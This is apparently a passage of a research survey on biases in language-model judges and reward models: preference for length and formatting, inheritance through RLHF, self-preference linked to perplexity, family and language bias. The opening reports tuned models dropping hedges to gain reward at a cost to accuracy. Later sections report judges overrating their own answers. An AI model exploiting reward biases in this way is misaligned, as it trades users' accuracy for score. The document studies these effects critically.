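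Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to dropped hedges. Hedges add words and reward models penalise them, so a model can drop them to shorten an answer without losing reward. This fits current reward models' bias towards assertive answers. Accuracy may fall simply because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

In an earlier case involving formatting, Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after its developers fine-tuned it on data meant to reduce several biases, though not format bias specifically. The model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5% of test pairs, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

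Standard tests can miss such shifts because they score a fixed set of answers, whereas tuning changes which answers the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can reliably tell a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. They also re-examined a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

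## Does a judge inherit the preferences of its reward model?

RLHF can make a chat model write longer answers, but the model inherits the reward model's preference for length as a judge only if RLHF also makes it rate other models' long answers more highly. The training objective doesn't guarantee this, because verdicts are rewarded only if the training prompts include judging tasks.

The formula for the best possible tuned model shows where the reward model's preference ends up. Solving it for the rewards of two answers to the same request gives

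r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β × [ln(p_tuned(y₁)/p_start(y₁)) − ln(p_tuned(y₂)/p_start(y₂))]

Anyone with the model from before and after tuning could therefore recover the reward model's preference between two answers by comparing how much tuning raised the probability of writing each one. But a judge doesn't make this calculation when it compares answers. The preference carries over only if the model uses some of the same internal features to write a good answer and to recognise one. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from models acting as judges.

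### Writing long answers and preferring them

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compared the same models as writers and as judges. To see what the models aim for when writing, they asked for five versions of each answer, deserving scores from 1 to 5. To see what the models favour when judging, they had them choose between two existing answers. They then scored each factor, such as length, by how often it went together with the better answer:

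factor score = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs, including ties)

A length score of 1 means the better answer is always the longer one. When writing summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o had a length score of 0.978 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.906, and length was the top factor for both. Human raters cared most about whether a summary kept the post's intent (0.596) and its level of formality (0.594).

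Oh and colleagues also ranked the factors by score and compared each model's ranking with the human one. In the table, 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Match with human ranking when writing | Match when judging |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.200 | 0.244 |
| Tülu 2.5, 13B reward model | −0.156 | 0.511 |
| Tülu 2.5, 70B reward model | 0.111 | 0.644 |
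| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.111 | 0.733 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.289 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4o | 0.156 | 0.822 |

GPT-4o writes longer answers when asked for a high-scoring one, but its verdicts depend on much the same factors as people's. As a judge, it criticised its own summaries for unnecessary details such as exact ages, the kind it added when asked for a high score. Asking for an answer that deserves a 2 is an odd way to find out what a model aims for, although the answers written for a score of 5 were the closest to the models' ordinary output. A close match with human rankings also doesn't rule out bias, because the human raters may have been biased too.

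The two Tülu models come closest to a direct test of inheritance. Both have 13 billion parameters and were trained with PPO, but one used a 13B reward model and the other a 70B one. The larger reward model ranked the factors more like people do, and so did the judge trained with it. This would be expected if judges inherit their reward model's preferences, but the evidence is weak. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of ten factors, which form 45 pairs, so the rise from 0.511 to 0.644 amounts to three pairs changing order. Each judge also agreed with the human choice only about 52% of the time.

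### Judges trained on preference labels

Some developers train a judge directly on the labels, either by fine-tuning a language model to write verdicts or by using a reward model as the judge. These judges can learn a bias from the labels without first learning it as a writing habit that then affects their judging. If labels are the source of the bias, these judges should show it most clearly.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds alongside ordinary chat models. They took pairs of answers with human preference labels and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite them so that the worse answer gained a feature, such as length or attractive formatting, and the better answer lost it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the better answer was still better. A judge's sensitivity is the share of its originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite.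 The length test had 291 pairs and the formatting test had 304.

| Judge | Type | Sensitivity to length | Sensitivity to formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | chat model | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Kimi K2 | chat model | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | chat model | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | chat model | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | chat model | 36.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | chat model | 41.2% | 22.4% |
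| GPT-3.5 Turbo | chat model | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | fine-tuned judge | 23.9% | 47.9% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | fine-tuned judge | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| JudgeLM-7B | fine-tuned judge | 59.1% | 35.9% |
| Auto-J-13B | fine-tuned judge | 73.8% | 61.9% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | reward model | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | reward model | 21.4% | 50.2% |
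| Skywork v0.2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | reward model | 22.2% | 46.8% |

Three of the four fine-tuned judges are very sensitive to length, but the two newest Skywork reward models are about as robust as the best chat models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the Skywork models' larger and better-curated preference data. The judges in the table differ in size, age and base model, so the comparison between types is rough. Still, training a judge more directly on preference labels clearly doesn't have to make it more biased.

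Zhou and colleagues also changed the preference data while keeping the base model fixed. They trained one scoring judge on ordinary preference pairs and another on the same pairs plus OffsetBias data, in which the rejected answers look good but contain serious errors. Adding the OffsetBias data reduced average sensitivity across nine biases from 33.3% to 29.6% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 31.2% to 27.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, which adds rejected answers that deliberately emphasise each biased feature and also changes the training loss, reduced it to 12.2% with Qwen and 9.3% with Llama.

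The data therefore shapes a directly trained judge. But the two judges trained with the new method were more accurate on the rewritten pairs than on the originals (80.5% against 75.5% for Qwen, 83.7% against 77.2% for Llama). If they had only learned to ignore the added features, their accuracy should have been about equal on both sets. They may instead have learned to count length and nice formatting against an answer.

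### Comparing judges across training stages

The obvious experiment is to compare a general chat model's judgments just before and just after preference tuning. None of the studies discussed here reports this comparison for length or formatting.

Zhou and colleagues come close to testing this. They tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge before and after reinforcement learning on ordinary preference labels, and its average sensitivity across twelve biases fell from 26.9% to 20.7%. More training on preference labels can therefore make a judge less biased. However, the model was already a tuned chat model, and the training rewarded correct verdicts instead of answers that score well. The model was also trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning. The effect of ordinary RLHF could be quite different.

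They also tested three reward models built on different versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Starting model | Sensitivity to length | Sensitivity to formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 40.4% |

There is no trend from stage to stage, and with about 300 pairs per test, differences of this size may be noise. The reward model built on the base version, which had no chat tuning, was about as sensitive as the others. So a judge can acquire these biases without RLHF, either from pretraining or from the labels used to train it as a reward model.

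A second experiment would tune the same base model on preference data with and without a length skew, then use both versions as judges. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) did the tuning half, and found that training on pairs that expressed a preference for conciseness shortened a chat model's answers by 60%. Having the tuned model judge a few hundred pairs would have taken little extra work, but the published evaluation covers only its writing.

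Swapping the tuning data between two base models would show whether a bias comes from the data or the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran this experiment for a different set of biases. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, Tülu 2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They measured 32 biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring (drifting towards a number mentioned in the question) and framing (responding differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality").

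Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector and tested whether the vectors cluster by base model or by instruction dataset. They used the silhouette score, which approaches 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and is near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by dataset and 0.014 at random. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, though even a score of 0.104 means the clusters overlap a lot.

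Tuning did matter in this experiment, but it seems to have brought out a tendency whose direction depended on the base model. On one measure of belief bias, where the believability of a conclusion affects whether a model accepts an argument as valid, both untuned models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the tuning datasets, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive.

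Itzhak and colleagues' findings may not extend to length bias, because they didn't measure preferences for length or style, didn't use the models as judges, and swapped instruction data rather than preference data. If length bias did work the same way, the same preference labels could produce opposite biases in different models, which would count against the inheritance explanation. Singhal and colleagues' balancing experiment suggests that length bias depends more on the labels than the biases Itzhak and colleagues studied do.

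### Does length matter because of information?

Any account of inheritance has to establish how much of a judge's preference for length is a bias at all. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, proposes that length mostly matters through the information that longer answers contain. It splits the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

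quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable, given its correctness, consistency and tone. By definition, it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, and it normally grows with length.

To test the two parts, they used 805 instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. GPT-4 wrote the answers, supplied the baseline answers and judged the comparisons. First they varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic and rambling answers all won well under half of their comparisons, while logical and relevant ones won more than half. Pasting the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, also reduced the win rate below 50%.

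Then they asked for concise or detailed answers without otherwise restricting quality. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. To compare GPT-4's verdicts with people's, they had 25 researchers and technology professionals judge the same answers, and they repeated the comparison with answers from two other models. The table shows win rates in per cent against the standard baseline, and the last column shows the gap between detailed and concise answers.

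| Writer of the answers | Human raters: concise / detailed | GPT-4 as judge: concise / detailed | Gap: human / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.8 / 61.6 | 16.0 / 65.8 | 50.8 / 49.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.7 / 46.1 | 11.1 / 50.8 | 40.5 / 39.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 9.2 / 45.5 | 13.2 / 42.7 | 36.3 / 29.5 |

GPT-4 responded to the extra detail no more strongly than people did. This test therefore shows no sign that RLHF or anything else exaggerated a human preference, though GPT-4 and people could both still overrate detail.

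Extra length helps only up to a point. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write to a word limit, its win rate rose from 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words. They attribute the drop to lower desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent. But they don't measure desirability separately, so their framework could explain either a rise or a fall after the fact. Their measure of information also rises with length in ordinary answers, so only the pasted answers separate information from length, and a judge may mark those down just because they look broken.

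Hu and colleagues nevertheless trace length bias to RLHF in an appendix, through much the same steps as the inheritance explanation. As evidence, they report that preferred answers are generally longer in 14 preference datasets. They also report that ten reward models all score the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, with averages of 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 1.16 for concise ones.

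But the human raters also preferred the detailed answers to the concise ones by a wide margin, so the reward models may have been right. Two of the 14 datasets are versions of UltraFeedback, with labels from GPT-4 instead of people. More importantly, the evidence covers only reward models and doesn't show whether judges inherit their preferences. Hu and colleagues could have tested this with Tülu 2, which they compared before and after DPO at three sizes. DPO made the answers 39 to 45% longer, but GPT-4 did all the judging.

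### Other reasons to favour long answers

A judge could favour length without inheriting that preference from a reward model. Like a reward model trained on unbiased labels, it may use length as a clue to quality when the content doesn't settle which answer is better. Oh and colleagues found that their annotators preferred the summary the model had scored higher, usually the longer one, in 57 to 76% of pairs. So even in summarisation, where brevity is part of the task, length and quality often go together.

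Pretraining may also contribute to length and formatting biases, since careful explanations in pretraining text tend to be long and well organised. Zhou and colleagues suggest that pretraining is why these biases are so persistent, but they don't test this. Prompting a base model to act as a judge could help test it, if the model could follow the instructions reliably enough.

Long answers are also harder to check. A judge that can't find the error in a long answer may judge it by how thorough it looks. If so, stronger judges should be less biased. Zhou and colleagues found this among judges that write out their verdicts. After the same bias-aware training, sensitivity fell noticeably as Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In scoring judges it was low at every size, so training can apparently remove much of the bias without making the judge more capable. Giving the judge a correct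 reference answer would help to separate the explanations, because it should weaken a preference for length that comes from difficulty in checking more than one that comes from training.

Human raters may have the same difficulty. If so, it could be the original cause of the bias, and inheritance the way it spread.

### Length and style in current judges

If all chat models inherited a human taste for long and polished answers, they should all favor such answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested this with pairs of answers designed to deserve a tie. In some pairs, the content was the same but one answer used markdown, which produces headings, bold text and lists. In others, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The scores are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other one.

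| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The formatting results mostly fit the idea that judges inherit a preference for formatting and amplify it somewhat. On 30 of the markdown pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human rate. Two annotators are very few, but the larger studies of human labels also found that people liked lists.

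The length results are harder to explain by a shared human taste. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favours formatting but not length, so a general preference for polish can't explain its verdicts. Its length score of −0.12 comes from only 50 expansion pairs and may not differ from zero. All five judges usually preferred a complete answer to one cut off partway (88 to 100% accuracy), so even the two that didn't prefer expansions could detect missing content.

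Measurements of length bias also disagree. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B clearly favour Soumik's expansions, although their length correlations were close to zero in the audit by Norman and colleagues, which used naturally occurring answers that differ in more than length. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), most judges scored verbose answers slightly lower than clean ones. Judges that assess answers about images seem to resist length bias less well than text-only judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them more vulnerable to a wordier restatement of the same answer than to a change of order.

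A weak or reversed length preference in a judge doesn't refute inheritance if the reward models changed first. Fein and colleagues found reversals in reward models, and Lukassen and colleagues found them in judges, as inheritance predicts. But the same pattern would appear if models had become better at recognising padding, or if they had been trained directly on judging tasks. Unless the reward model behind a judge is known, inheritance can explain a preference in either direction, and developers rarely publish the reward models behind their commercial systems.

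Comparing judges with humans offers a partial check, because judges that inherited human preferences should at least tend to favour the same kinds of answers. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for differences between human and judge preferences without deciding in advance which features to test. They converted both answers in each of 27,734 human-labelled pairs into vectors and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the vectors. This small network describes each difference using a few features from a fixed set of 32. GPT-5.1 described each feature from its five strongest examples, and another model checked the description on 100 further pairs. For each of the 18 features that passed, they estimated how much it raised an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length fixed.

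GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all favoured answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embrace flexibility and uncertainty, while the human raters leaned the other way. GPT-5.1 and Claude were also about six percentage points less favourable than people to answers that fulfil harmful requests. Developers' safety training, which may have little to do with what ordinary raters like, is an obvious source of that preference for refusing.

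Wedgwood and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 favours longer, more formal academic advice, while Reddit users favour concise, informal comments. The judge agreed with the users on only about 30% of the academic and legal pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.1 may prefer the opposite of what the users prefer, but accidentally reversed labels would produce the same figure.

On the main dataset, the three judges agreed with one another about 82% of the time and with the human raters about 70% of the time. Individual human votes are noisy, so some of this gap would appear even if the judges had learned the average human preference perfectly. But noise can't easily explain why all three judges have the opposite preference from the human raters on concreteness. Either the people who labelled the judges' training data had different tastes from these raters, or the preference came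 from something else the models share, such as similar pretraining text or labels written by other models.

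## Do judges prefer text they find predictable?

Some of the preferences that judges share may not come from human labels. One candidate is a preference for predictable text. The familiarity explanation uses this idea to account for judges that favour their own answers. It has three premises:

1. A model's own text has low perplexity for it.
2. Judges favour low-perplexity text by more than people do.
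3. This preference accounts for self-preference: a judge overrates its own answers because it finds them predictable.

A model almost always finds its own text predictable, because it writes by picking tokens to which it gives a high probability. It is harder to show that judges are biased towards predictable text. Typos, bad grammar and changes of subject all raise perplexity, so a judge that favours low perplexity may just be recognising good writing. The more informative studies therefore compare judges' ratings with people's ratings of the same texts.

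### Ratings and perplexity

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of machine-written news summaries with experts' ratings. The table gives the average perplexity of the summaries given each coherence rating, and of the articles they summarised.

| Coherence rating | Summary: GPT-4 | Summary: experts | Article: GPT-4 | Article: experts |
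|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The experts slightly favoured predictable summaries, and GPT-4 favoured them much more. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles, although it was supposed to rate only the summaries. The perplexities measure how predictable the texts were to an older, related model (GPT-3), not to GPT-4 itself.

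In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) subtracted the human score for each text from the judge's score and correlated the difference with the text's log-probability. A positive correlation means the judge overrates probable text. For sentences that express structured data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama-2-13B. It was higher for relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20), perhaps because people also give probable text high marks for fluency.

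These figures have two weaknesses. The probabilities for GPT-3.5 also came from Llama-2-13B, and the measure is total log-probability, which falls as a text gets longer, so it mixes predictability with brevity.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), text that the judge found more predictable, as measured by perplexity, tended to score higher on all 11 qualities tested. These included originality and novelty, even though one might expect original writing to be harder to predict. However, incoherent writing is also hard to predict, and a judge should give it low scores.

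### GPT-4's preference for its own answers

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first posted in 2024) is the main study of familiarity as a cause of self-preference. It uses 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's request, answers from two models and a human vote. The eight judges were models whose own answers appear in the data. Wataoka and colleagues showed each judge the answers in both orders and averaged its probabilities of choosing A or B.

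They took their measure from research on fairness. A classifier satisfies "equal opportunity" if it is equally good at recognising deserving cases from different groups. Here the deserving answer is the one the human preferred, and the groups are the judge's own answers and those of other models:

bias = P(judge picks its own | human picked it) − P(judge picks the other | human picked the other)

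When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, a recall of 0.945. When they preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 118 of 278 cases, a recall of 0.425. The difference of 0.520 was the largest bias among the eight judges.

The measure treats human votes as correct, though, and they are noisy. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is really better in 95% of its pairs and that people pick the better answer 92% of the time. People would then prefer GPT-4's answer in 88% of pairs, as they did in this data. GPT-4's answer would still be better in 62% of the remaining pairs. A perfect judge would pick GPT-4's answer in that 62% and get a bias score of 0.62, despite having no self-preference.

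The 95% and 92% are invented but plausible, because two such people would agree with each other 85% of the time, compared with 81% in the MT-Bench study. Voting noise alone can therefore give a strong model a high score and a weak model a negative one.

To test whether perplexity caused the bias, Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of each answer given the request. They sorted the pairs of answers into bins by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and people chose answer A in each bin. If the judge's choices change more from bin to bin than people's do, the judge favours predictable text more than people do.

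| Judge | Self-preference | Favours low perplexity more than people do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.520 | not tested |
| Vicuna-13B | clearly positive | yes |
| Koala-13B | clearly positive | yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | near zero | not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | near zero | yes |
| oasst-pythia-12b | negative | yes |
| dolly-v2-12b | negative | no |
| stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b | negative | no |

Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they could not test the explanation on the judge with the largest bias. They added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, all of which responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. But the data contains no human votes on those models' answers, so this result doesn't link perplexity to self-preference.

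The judge oasst-pythia-12b is a problem for the familiarity explanation. Its own text is predictable to it, and it favours predictable text more than people do, yet it underrates its own answers. Either something else outweighs familiarity in its case, or the apparent underrating comes from noise in the votes.

The study's best evidence for the explanation comes from comparing pairs that included an answer by the judge with pairs that didn't. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers, so authorship seemed to add little beyond perplexity. The exceptions were dolly and stablelm, the two judges that didn't fit the perplexity pattern well. However, Vicuna-7B and oasst-pythia-12b had no positive self-preference to explain, so only the results for Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B really test the explanation.

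Other results suggest that perplexity doesn't fully explain judges' bias. In the rubric study, Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing the stated author shifts scores even when the text stays the same.

### Predictable because the judge approves of it

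Perplexity may also reflect what a judge has learned to approve of. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explains that it can't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 just gives the list. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may judge answers by how well the answers follow the models' own policies. Training GPT-4 to add such explanations could lead it both to find them more predictable and to rate them higher.

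The formula for the best possible tuned model shows how this can happen. Taking logarithms gives

ln p_tuned(y) = ln p_start(y) + r(y)/β − constant

where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y and the constant is the same for all answers to a request. An answer can thus have low perplexity for a tuned judge because it was already ordinary text, or because the reward model favoured answers like it. In the second case, a correlation between perplexity and verdicts could come from inheritance instead of familiarity. Measuring perplexity with the model from before tuning would help to separate the two, but none of the studies discussed here does this.

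### Four families judging one another

If judges prefer familiar text, they should also favour related models, which tend to write in similar ways. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. No judge scored its own text. They collected 9,312 judgments across 194 prompts, 6 pairs of families, 2 answer orders and 4 judges.

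To measure how much judges favor their own family, Awuni and colleagues held the family that wrote the answers fixed and changed the judge. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others also picks up answer quality, with which that difference correlated at 0.95. The difference was 16 points for Qwen, which wrote the best answers, and zero for Yi, which wrote the worst. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 to 1, where an answer gets 0.5 if the judge picks a different winner when the order of the two answers is reversed.

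| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

All four families received extra support from their own judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Every judge scored the same answers, so differences in quality that all judges see equally can't produce this lift. Adjusting for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons hardly changed the estimated family effect.

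Text from a judge's own family was also much more predictable to that judge. Over the first 400 characters of each answer, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for the judge's own family and −1.38 for other families, or perplexities of about 2 and 4.

Awuni and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts a judge's support for an answer, adjusting for quality, style and length. When the regression left out perplexity, the coefficient for a shared family was 0.299, a 35% increase in the odds of support. Adding the difference in log-probability reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, a 12% increase in the odds. The remaining family effect was statistically significant.

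Awuni and colleagues reject the conclusion that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, partly because coefficients from regressions of this kind can change when a new variable is added, even if that variable has nothing to do with the family effect. Suppose that a shared family triples the odds of winning on two equally common kinds of prompt. It raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75% on one kind and from 10% to 25% on the other. Over all prompts, the chance rises from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.3. Adding the kind of prompt to the regression would raise the estimate from 2.3 to 3, although the kind of prompt neither causes nor hides any of the family effect.

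Predictability and the judge's vote may also have a common cause. Models in a family may share training data that makes them write similar answers and favor the same qualities. The judge would then find those answers predictable and also vote for them, even if predictability had no influence on its vote. Or the judge may favor a real quality that happens to make text predictable. Log-probability could also partly stand in for the family label, because the restriction to 400 characters gives more weight to the opening of an answer, which may contain stock phrases typical of a family.

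The judges were also very sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall (78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen). Random inconsistency can't easily explain rates above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q gives conflicting verdicts with probability q² + (1 − q)², which matches Gemma's rate when q is about 0.88.

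Pairs whose winner changed when the order was swapped count as ties, so they add nothing to the measured family preference. Among pairs with the same winner in both orders, the average lift was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 across all pairs. Awuni and colleagues don't treat the higher figure as a corrected estimate, because selecting consistent pairs changes the mix of comparisons and gives some judges more weight than others.

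### Answers in different languages

If judges mainly favour what they find predictable, they should stop preferring English answers when the answers are equally predictable. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* with exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, and were told to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct.

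The researchers wanted to measure the perplexity of the answer, not of unfamiliar phrasing around it, so they first had the judge write its own answer to the question. They then had GPT-4.1 insert each exam answer into a reply written in the judge's style, and computed perplexity only over the inserted words.

In the plotted comparisons between English and Chinese answers, with M-Prometheus-14B as the judge, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity therefore accounted for about 9 to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation). At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

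Zhou, Luo and colleagues extended this to other languages by predicting the judge's preference first from perplexity alone, then from perplexity and language together. Adding language improved the predictions a lot for Yoruba and other languages with little training data, but less for Chinese. Low perplexity therefore can't explain the whole language bias, at least as they measured it.

They acknowledge that noise in the perplexities could exaggerate the role of language. Controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of perplexity's true effect, and the rest can appear in the language terms. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages because models split words into different numbers of tokens depending on the language.

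The preference for English may not be general. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) compared English and Chinese versions of answers and found that all four judges chose the Chinese version more often when they didn't declare a tie. These judges were most accurate in English, so a judge can be more accurate in a language without favouring it.

### A fluent wrong answer and an awkward right one

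Familiarity and quality usually go together, so cases where they conflict are the most informative. Suppose someone asks only for a date. One answer is long and written in smooth, ordinary prose but gives the wrong date, while another gives the right date in clumsy but understandable sentences. If familiarity drives judges' verdicts, they should choose the wrong answer more often than people who know the date do.

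A wrong date barely raises an answer's perplexity, even when the judge knows the right one. If the judge gives the wrong date a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error adds about ln(1,000)/100, or 0.07, to the average negative log-probability of a 100-token answer, which raises perplexity by about 7%. Clumsy wording throughout the answer could easily double it. A judge that relied on perplexity would then choose a fluent answer with the wrong date over a clumsy one with the right date.

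Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) come close to testing this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked judges whether short factual answers were correct, with and without the reasoning that led to them. In their main comparison on one set of questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it, so fluent reasoning led it to accept many more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, dropping from 43.0% to 18.8%.

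To disrupt the reasoning, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted. In this experiment, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

| Judge | Original reasoning | Irrelevant sentences at the start | Irrelevant sentences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
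| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With the irrelevant sentences at the start, GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of answers. Even if all of those were correct, it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct answers. A judge can therefore reject most correct answers when their reasoning is awkward.

Perplexity may not be the reason, however. The inserted sentences were fluent but irrelevant, and a judge can reasonably treat irrelevance as a sign of poor reasoning. The effect of their position also fits poorly with a simple preference for low perplexity. The same four sentences should raise average perplexity by roughly the same amount at either end, but they lowered GPT-4o's acceptance by 30 points at one end and 9 at the other. Tu and colleagues did not measure perplexity, so this is only an inference.

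### Rewording the answers

Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would vary an answer's predictability while holding its quality fixed. None of the judge experiments discussed here does this with measured perplexities, but Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, come closest. Their five judges compared answers to questions about long stories and articles. Each answer gave a chosen option and an explanation. The most relevant cases are those where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

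In one experiment, another model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. If judges prefer familiar text, this should make the answer less attractive to the judge, because small edits to a model's text usually make it less predictable to that model. After the edits, judges chose their own wrong answers less often. Lower quality is unlikely to explain this, because people rated the original and edited versions as equally good, and the same edits affected judges less when they compared answers by two other models.

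The opposite experiment gave evidence against the familiarity explanation. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, which should have made that answer more predictable to the judge and so more attractive. Instead, the judges chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng think that once both answers have the same style, the judge picks the one it agrees with. This would explain why its own answer still wins, but not fully why it wins more often than before. Perhaps paraphrasing also removed some of what made the rival's answer convincing.

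They also swapped the explanations, pairing the judge's preferred option with its rival's explanation and vice versa. The three stronger judges became more inclined to choose the rival's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written themselves. This fits a preference for familiar text, although the judges may have responded to the arguments rather than the wording.

Rewriting both answers in a new style also reduces self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite two models' answers this way, and some bias remained. Style therefore seems to matter, but these experiments can't show whether perplexity is the reason.

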